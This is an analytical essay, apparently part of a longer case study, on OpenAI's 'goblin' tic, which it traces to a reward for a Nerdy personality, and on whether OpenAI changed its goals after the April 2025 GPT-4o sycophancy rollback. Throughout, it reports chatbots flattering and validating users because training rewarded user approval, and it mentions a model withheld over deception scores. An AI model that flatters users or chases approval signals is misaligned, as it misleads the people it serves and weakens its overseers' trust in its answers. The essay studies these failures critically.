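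OpenAI's chart complicates the claim about transfer. Northeastern Global News' *ChatGPT has a goblin problem* (2026) reproduces the chart, which shows how goblin mentions changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for each personality. Mentions rose by 3,881.4% for Nerdy, to roughly 40 times the earlier level, by 737.3% for Quirky and by 452.9% for Cynical, while Professional and Efficient barely changed or fell slightly. If the habit had spread equally across personalities, these figures should be much closer together. It may have transferred mainly to similar styles, or the sober prompts may have suppressed it. OpenAI's training comparison covered only answers with and without the Nerdy prompt, so it can't show which explanation is right.

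A separate cause that made creature words more common everywhere could also explain the equal growth in the two conditions, because it would have raised both rates in proportion. The reward audit makes transfer the more likely explanation, but OpenAI could have tested it more directly with an ablation, training one model with the Nerdy reward and one without, then comparing how often they mentioned goblins. It reported no such experiment in either year.

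The Nerdy reward may also have amplified the goblin habit rather than started it. OpenAI acknowledged that the habit might predate GPT-5.1, and according to Gizmodo some users had been noticing it for at least a year. The ratings reward may likewise have amplified flattery that was already there.

OpenAI hasn't publicly addressed whether recycled answers could also have passed sycophancy from one model to the next. ChatGPT's fine-tuning examples in 2025 also came partly from existing models. If some of those examples were too flattering, the next model could have learned flattery from them even after the company fixed the reward. This may be why OpenAI had to penalize sycophancy in GPT-5 as well as fix whatever had gone wrong in April, though that is a guess.

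The older post goes deeper in one respect, because it also covers testing and the decision to launch, while the goblin post is almost entirely about training. The goblin post doesn't explain why nobody had noticed what the Nerdy reward favoured before using it, or why the company reused the model's answers without checking them for tics. OpenAI followed one chain of causes further in 2026, but it stopped before reaching organisational causes, which is where root causes should lie by NASA's standard.

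### Was the fix superficial?

Outsiders found OpenAI's most visible fix for the problem before the company explained it. On 28 April, Willison (2026) quoted an instruction for Codex that had come with GPT-5.5 the week before. It banned talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Gizmodo noticed that the instruction appeared twice in the prompt. Wired reported on it that Tuesday, and OpenAI published its explanation the next day, following days of speculation according to PC Gamer's *After days of speculation over hard-coded anti-goblin bias from OpenAI*.

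Andy Berman, who runs the software company Runlayer, mocked the fix on X. He wrote that OpenAI had rewarded creature metaphors in one personality, that the habit had leaked into all of them, and that the company had responded with a system prompt telling the model never to talk about goblins. eWeek's *OpenAI Tries to Exorcise Goblins, Gremlins, and Trolls From ChatGPT* quotes the post.

This is fair for GPT-5.5 but leaves out the rest of what OpenAI did. The company retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward that favoured goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. When employees noticed the goblins in early testing, the company added the instruction as a stopgap, like the prompt edit of April 2025. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for anyone who wanted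 the creatures back.

Christoph Riedl, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, criticised the industry more broadly. "This time it's goblins and next time it's something else," he told Northeastern Global News. He said AI companies work in "a pressure cooker" and have limited capacity to test models before release. They commit a whole data centre to training for months, have little influence over it once it starts, and may not discover an unwanted habit until long afterwards.

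Riedl attributes such habits partly to users' feedback, but OpenAI said it designed the goblin reward to encourage a personality and didn't mention user ratings. If Riedl is wrong on this point, the case is more worrying, because a company that stopped training on users' approval could still build a reward that favours something nobody intended.

The blogger predicts that if the goblins are removed, another marker of personality will replace them. That seems plausible, because filtering out creature words doesn't remove the underlying preference for forced whimsy. Removing the reward should help more, but only if no other reward encourages the same whimsy.

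OpenAI's figures don't yet show whether the deeper fixes worked. Its chart shows goblin mentions falling in GPT-5.4 after Nerdy ended, but Nerdy had produced two thirds of them. If its users had switched to a personality with an average rate of mentions, the total would have dropped by about 66% without any change to the model. Mentions rose again in GPT-5.5, which never had the Nerdy personality. That fits OpenAI's explanation, since the contaminated data was already in use, but it could also mean the company missed a cause. Testing the deeper fixes would require a model trained from the start without the reward or the creature-filled examples. OpenAI published no figures for such a model and may not have had one, since Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* says GPT-5.5 was released only a week before the post.

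### Better tools and a slow start

The investigation is still decent evidence that OpenAI had become better at tracing its own mistakes. This time it followed up one researcher's impression with a count, whereas in April 2025 it launched the update despite testers' unease. OpenAI wrote that the work also produced new tools for auditing models and fixing problems "at their root", though it didn't describe them.

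Two other OpenAI projects from early 2026 better show what such tools can do. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes one of them, which uses reasoning models to find unknown faults from how users respond. This should work well for mentions of goblins, which annoy people, but probably less well for flattery, because it pleases many users.

The other project is more relevant to the GPT-4o update. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGO, a tool that turns a reward model's hidden preferences into written grading rules. One language model proposes rules, and another uses them to choose the better answer in each pair. The first model keeps revising the rules, and it earns a higher reward the more closely those choices match the reward model's.

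The researchers tried this on two reward models. One had learned from people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the other from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. The first model's rules favoured accepting the user's premise "rather than questioning it" and confirming the user's view in a confident tone, while the second's discouraged excessive validation. Sodhi and colleagues described the bias in the first set as mild sycophancy, and warned that training on it without oversight could amplify flattery, as in the GPT-4o case.

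This is the closest OpenAI has come to publishing evidence for its 2025 explanation, but the evidence has gaps. The two groups saw different prompts and answers, which may account for some of the contrast. The rules for ordinary users matched that group's reward model on only about 76% of pairs, where guessing would get 50%. Sodhi and colleagues didn't train a chatbot on either reward model to see how much it would flatter people, or examine the thumbs reward from April.

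The delay counts against OpenAI. About four months passed between the first count in November and the link to Nerdy in March, and the company trained new models in the meantime. Ignoring a harmless tic was reasonable at the time, but when models learn from earlier models' answers, a fault can spread while the company waits to see if it matters.

*'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that OpenAI adopted a framework in September 2026 for disclosing misaligned behaviour sooner, whether or not it had "fully explained or mitigated" the problem. It's unclear whether the framework would cover the goblin behaviour.

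### Why sycophancy is harder to trace

A computer can search millions of answers for "goblin" in minutes, though someone still had to work out that the mentions of frogs weren't part of the problem. Flattery can't be found with a word search. "Great idea" is sycophantic only if the idea is bad, so a grader has to judge the idea as well as the reply.

Companies can automate that judgement, with some loss of reliability. In a passage that Willison quoted in May 2026, Anthropic described using a classifier to check whether its chatbot, Claude, pushed back, held its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. These figures depend on what the classifier counts as sycophancy, and human graders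 disagree about that too.

It was also easier for OpenAI to be open about goblins. Nobody had sued the company over them, and its chief executive was joking about them on X. By 2026 a detailed analysis of the GPT-4o update could have become evidence in several wrongful-death cases.

The difficulty of measuring sycophancy still doesn't explain why OpenAI has published no comparable audit of the ratings reward. The method it used in the goblin investigation doesn't require retraining. OpenAI could take answers to the same prompt from the April training run, use a grader to separate the flattering ones from the candid ones, and check which kind the reward scored higher. It already had such a grader when it trained GPT-5.

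## Did OpenAI change its goals or only its checks?

The newspaper Argyris studied improved its controls but kept the rivalry that had caused its worst errors. OpenAI's testing has clearly improved since April 2025. To tell whether its goals also changed, one has to look at what the company did when a more honest ChatGPT proved less popular.

### Usage and personality after the rollback

OpenAI first described its goals at length in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published on 4 August, three months after the rollback and three days before GPT-5. The company wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave "having done what you came for", and that less time in the product often means the product worked. But it also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

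OpenAI argued that its goals "are aligned with yours" because people whom ChatGPT genuinely helps will want to use it more and will subscribe. That is probably true of most users. But return visits are a good measure only if the converse is also true, that people who return have been helped. HH, which had a better return rate, is a counterexample.

A subscriber pays the same for ten messages as for a thousand, so OpenAI has less reason than a social network to keep people talking. Advertising would give it more reason to do so. Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’* reports that the company paused its work on advertising in December 2025.

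In the August statement, OpenAI also wrote that it had "changed how we use feedback" since the rollback, but didn't explain how. It began suggesting breaks during long sessions, in a pop-up with two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". A reminder is a weak fix, but a company that only wanted people to spend more time on its product wouldn't have added one. OpenAI promised that its goal of helping people thrive "won't change" while its approach would "keep evolving". Read literally, that describes single-loop learning, though the goal is so broad that nobody would expect it to change.

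GPT-5 then replaced GPT-4o. OpenAI had advertised the new model as "less effusively agreeable", and many users found it cold, according to a Wall Street Journal report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, reposted by Low (2025) in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. One user told Altman on Reddit that the upgrade had "killed off someone I have grown to appreciate as a friend", and asked him to count such bonds as a measure of success.

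OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers needed more time to move their work to the new model and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth".

OpenAI's measurements showed that the restored GPT-4o was nearly three times as sycophantic as gpt-5-main. So the company was willing to accept that level of sycophancy in a model people chose for themselves. In its defence, free users didn't get GPT-4o back, and by the autumn OpenAI was routing sensitive conversations to GPT-5 even when a subscriber had picked GPT-4o.

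In mid-October Altman wrote on social media that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and promised a ChatGPT with more of the personality people had liked in GPT-4o. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that users could now choose styles such as "candid" or "friendly", and that adults would soon be able to have erotic conversations. OpenAI left it to a new council of outside experts to consider how erotica might affect people's well-being.

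That month Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling all employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees with access to the company's Slack. His message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. The Journal also reports an October code orange about growth, and says OpenAI had declared one about sycophancy in the spring.

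A target for daily users leaves open how the company should reach it:

daily users = weekly users × average days of use per week ÷ 7

Suppose that 800 million people use ChatGPT each week, on an average of 3.5 days (the second figure is invented). That makes an average of 400 million users a day. OpenAI could raise this to 420 million by attracting another 40 million weekly users, or by getting the existing ones to come back on an average of 3.675 days. New users need a reason to try ChatGPT, but existing ones might come back more often just because it agrees with them.

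OpenAI tightened its written rules in the same month. According to its release notes, on 27 October it added a section to the Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. Neither developers nor users can override this section. The company also extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania.

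TBPN Digest's *OpenAI CFO acknowledges ChatGPT growth slowdown tied to content restrictions* (2025) summarises a leaked investor call in which Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, reportedly said that restrictions introduced in early August had reduced engagement. OpenAI planned to loosen them for adults from December. The account is second-hand and doesn't specify the restrictions.

In early December Altman declared a "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models on LM Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. He told staff to pause side projects for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". He wanted OpenAI at the top of LM Arena.

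The Journal report in Low explains why this request was sensitive. Staff called GPT-4o's training on users' choices LUPO, for "local user preference optimization". Early versions that relied heavily on it hardly improved on internal tests of science or reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena. One person who worked on the model described its effect on daily users as a "wow" bump. Some staff warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on them in later updates.

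The Journal understood Altman's memo as a call to rely more on users' feedback, seven months after OpenAI had blamed the April failure partly on too much of it. But "better use" of signals doesn't have to mean more use. A company could, for example, discard votes for answers that a grader marks as flattery. OpenAI told the Journal that it had since adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence, and that it balanced such feedback with expert review. Altman also asked for more personalisation, although the company had acknowledged in May that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse.

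OpenAI's release notes for early 2026 list several small corrections of tone. On 22 January it rewrote GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make the model more conversational and better at adapting its tone, which sounds similar to the instruction it had deleted in April 2025. On 10 February it made the same model "more measured and grounded". In March it cut back on teasers such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT-5.3 Instant. Teasers probably get people to send another message, so OpenAI seems to have been willing to lose a little usage by reducing them.

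OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, six months after bringing it back. Only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, which would be about 800,000 people if the company was counting all 800 million weekly users. That share is a poor measure of how many people wanted the model, since free users couldn't select it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users were protesting again, partly because they found its successor cold.

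GPT-4o's retirement is weak evidence of a change in goals, because OpenAI didn't give sycophancy as a reason. It wrote that feedback from the model's fans had "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that it could retire GPT-4o now that the resulting improvements were in place. It also promised fewer "overly cautious or preachy responses".

Growth remained a priority in 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* reports that Altman told employees in February that ChatGPT was again growing by more than 10% a month. The company had aimed for one billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but missed the target, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

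OpenAI seems to have published nothing new in autumn 2026 on how sycophantic ChatGPT was or how much weight the company gave to return visits. *Egy korszak véget ér* ("An era ends"), a Hungarian article published by PCWPlus in October, describes a push to stop ChatGPT from being sycophantic, but its figures are the ones OpenAI published with GPT-5 more than a year earlier. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra was bigger news, but flattery wasn't among that model's reported faults.

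### The argument for double-loop learning

The argument that OpenAI changed a governing variable has three premises:

1. In April 2025 OpenAI followed a rule that favourable data from users outranks a doubt nobody has measured, and this rule was a governing variable.
2. On 2 May 2025 the company reversed the rule in writing.
3. In September 2026 it withheld a model because of the model's behaviour, so it acted on the reversal.

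One launch can't establish the first premise, because OpenAI may have overruled its testers only once. The Journal's account of LUPO describes a second case, in which engineers also followed users' choices over a worry that staff had no numbers to support. Because this happened once in training and once in the decision to launch, it looks more likely to be a habit than a lapse.

It's less clear that OpenAI's habit of trusting users' reactions was a governing variable, because it concerns which evidence to trust, and the usual examples are goals. Still, Argyris worried about policies too, and "go with the users" is a policy that limited what managers considered in April. One could object that OpenAI trusted users' reactions only because it wanted a popular product, which would make the policy just a means to that goal. This is the problem of layered goals again, and the premise holds only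 for the layer at which people decide on releases.

The second premise is well supported. OpenAI promised more than a sycophancy test, which alone would have been a single-loop correction. It also wrote "We need to be critical of metrics that conflict with qualitative testing" and accepted that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly. This changes how the company is supposed to make decisions, including about faults it has no test for yet.

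But a published rule shows only what OpenAI says it will do, which Argyris called an espoused theory, and there is little evidence of how the company decides under pressure. In December 2025, during the code red, executives overruled some employees who wanted to delay GPT-5.2, according to the Journal report in Low. This shows that executives could still put the schedule ahead of staff requests for a delay. It didn't necessarily break the promise, because the employees reportedly wanted time to make the model better, and the report mentions no concern about its behaviour.

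The third premise is true but supports the conclusion less than it seems to. Jackson reports that OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra because of measured regressions, whereas the April 2025 rule concerned doubts that nobody had measured. There is no public case of OpenAI holding back a popular model that scored well because its testers were uneasy.

The cancellation still matters, because poor scores for deception might not have delayed a launch at all in April 2025, but by 2026 they could stop a flagship model. OpenAI had promised to act on both "proxy measurements" and "qualitative signals". It kept the first part of that promise, but acting on qualitative signals is what would have stopped HH.

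### The argument for single-loop learning

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. The governing variable behind the April launch was growth in return visits.
2. Neither of OpenAI's posts about the failure names that goal.
3. The company kept pursuing it afterwards.

If all three are true, OpenAI corrected the error and left the goal that produced it alone.

The first premise goes a bit beyond the evidence. The return rate was an important measure by April 2025, and HH improved it. The Journal also reports that staff could see GPT-4o's contribution to daily users on internal dashboards, and that OpenAI promoted those numbers in town-hall meetings. People usually learn what an organisation values from what it celebrates, so this is good evidence that usage mattered. But OpenAI also paid close attention to LM Arena, which collects visitors' votes on single answers and doesn't measure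 whether they come back. HH also had to score well on intelligence and safety before any users tried it. It's safer to say that growth was one of several governing variables, and that nothing in the process limited how much sycophancy the company would accept to achieve it.

The second premise is correct, though OpenAI did disclose that it measured usage. Its 2 May post listed "usage patterns" among the things it compares in an A/B test. OpenAI didn't disclose that it wanted usage to rise, or that HH had raised it. It came a little closer to doing so in its first post, where it blamed short-term feedback.

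Someone at OpenAI may have questioned the goal despite the omission, since companies rarely discuss commercial targets in a postmortem. Three months later, OpenAI acknowledged that it tracks return rates, but it defended the measure and didn't connect it with the April launch.

The third premise has the most support. The August statement, Turley's 5% target, the code red and the goal of one billion weekly users all support it, and they come from OpenAI's own writing and from two newspapers with sources inside the company. The December memo is especially strong evidence because Altman called in it for better use of the kind of signal that had helped cause the failure.

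A defender of OpenAI can accept all this and reply that a usage goal can stay while the limits on it change. In this invented example, a company chooses among three versions of a chatbot:

| Version | Gain in daily users | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 0.03 |
| B | 3% | 0.05 |
| C | 6% | 0.12 |

A company that wants only growth releases C. If it adds a rule that the sycophancy score must stay below 0.06, it releases B and gives up half of the possible growth. It still wants as many users as possible, so anyone who saw only its targets would think nothing had changed.

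The reply is stronger than it first appears, because a limit on sycophancy fits Argyris's definition of a governing variable as well as a growth target does. A company that adds such a limit and keeps to it has changed its governing variables, even if it removed none of the old ones. But if managers raise the limit to 0.15 whenever growth disappoints, they will release C after all, and growth will have been the only governing variable.

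OpenAI's growth did disappoint in the autumn of 2025, so its behaviour afterwards is a fair test. The limits seem to have held on the company's tests for users in distress, after a small dip in GPT-5.1, even though OpenAI was making its models warmer over the same months. The content restrictions for adults held less well, if the account of Friar's call is accurate. Nobody outside the company can tell whether the limits on everyday flattery held, because OpenAI stopped publishing the sycophancy score after GPT-5.

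Defenders can also point out that OpenAI released GPT-5 although many users liked it less. A company that let user approval decide everything would presumably have kept GPT-4o's manner. This is decent evidence that a less flattering model could be released, but GPT-5 was a major upgrade that OpenAI had every reason to release whatever its tone. The company also may not have known how people would react. It reported how much sycophancy fell in early A/B tests of GPT-5, but not whether users in those tests preferred the new model or returned to it less often. Losing users would show a change in priorities only if OpenAI had expected the loss and accepted it for the sake of honesty.

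OpenAI's next steps fit the single-loop argument better. Once the reaction was clear, OpenAI restored GPT-4o within a day and spent the following months making GPT-5's successors more like GPT-4o. But a chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic. It can be friendly and still tell somebody that their business plan won't work, and the Model Spec has always asked for something like that. People who missed GPT-4o's help with creative writing weren't necessarily asking for flattery. OpenAI would have responded badly only if the warmer models also agreed with users who were wrong, and it no longer publishes measurements of that.

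### A changed release rule and an unchanged commercial goal

Both arguments may be partly right because they concern different decisions. OpenAI could have changed its rule for deciding whether to release a finished model and still want people to use ChatGPT as often as possible.

This fits the record better than either argument alone. It explains how OpenAI could set a target for daily users in 2025 and still cancel GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026. It also explains why, in the same October, the company promised a chatbot that could be a friend and wrote a rule against emotional reliance on it. People working on safety and people working on growth can both succeed in the same month if neither group has to give way to the other.

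OpenAI can defensibly want users to return while accepting limits on how it attracts them. It has to pay for expensive computing, and a chatbot can only help people if they use it. Many people come back because ChatGPT explained a lab result or fixed their code. Businesses commonly want more customers and accept limits on how they get them, and most people think a restaurant can want regulars and still take food safety seriously.

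However, the restaurant comparison leaves out training, which OpenAI's commercial goal affects along with the decision to launch. If user signals gain influence in training, each new model will be better at winning approval, including in ways that the tests miss. The release check would then have to catch more faults, and for those that users enjoy, it would depend on testers' unease, a kind of evidence that OpenAI has not yet publicly acted on. A changed release rule therefore protects users only if it can withstand constant pressure from the commercial goal.

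NASA had a similar arrangement after Challenger, and over the years the launch schedule regained its influence. OpenAI's limits are newer, and it learns much faster whether its checks work because it releases models every few weeks, while the shuttle flew only a few times a year. Lawsuits and state investigations also make it expensive for OpenAI to ignore those checks. But the code red came only seven months after the rollback, so the pressure returned much sooner than it did at NASA.

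### What would tell the readings apart

OpenAI's decisions in two kinds of case would distinguish the three readings. In the first, a model scores well and pleases users, but the testers have doubts. In the second, OpenAI knows before deciding whether to release a more honest version that users return to it less often.

| Reading | Popular model, testers have doubts | Honest version, fewer return visits |
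|---|---|---|
| OpenAI changed its goals | Holds it back | Releases it and accepts the loss |
| OpenAI changed only its checks | Releases it | Changes it until visits recover, even if honesty suffers |
| OpenAI changed its release rule, not its commercial goal | Holds it back | Releases it, then tries to win users back within fixed limits |

The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't show which of the three readings is right, because all of them allow for it. As a rough illustration with invented percentages, suppose an observer thinks that "changed its release rule" and "changed only its checks" are equally likely. If OpenAI would cancel a model with bad test scores 80% of the time under the first reading and 70% under the second, the cancellation raises the probability of the first from 50% to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.7), or about 53%. If OpenAI instead held back a popular, well-scoring model because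 of its testers, and this would happen 30% of the time under the first reading and 5% under the second, the probability would rise to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.05), or about 86%. One such case would be much stronger evidence of a changed release rule than several cancelled models with bad scores.

OpenAI may already have held back an update because of its testers' concerns. Companies don't normally announce updates they decide not to release, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that the release rule hasn't changed. The company could easily publish such a case, with the trial results and a description of what bothered the testers.

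Internal records could settle whether OpenAI changed its goals. The most useful would show how much weight training gave to user signals before and after the December 2025 memo, and the return rates from the A/B tests of GPT-5. If those tests had already shown that people came back less often, OpenAI accepted a loss it could have avoided. The plan behind Turley's 5% target would also help, if it included a limit on sycophancy that no team could relax to meet the target. The states that subpoenaed OpenAI's records in June 2026 may see some of these records before the public does.
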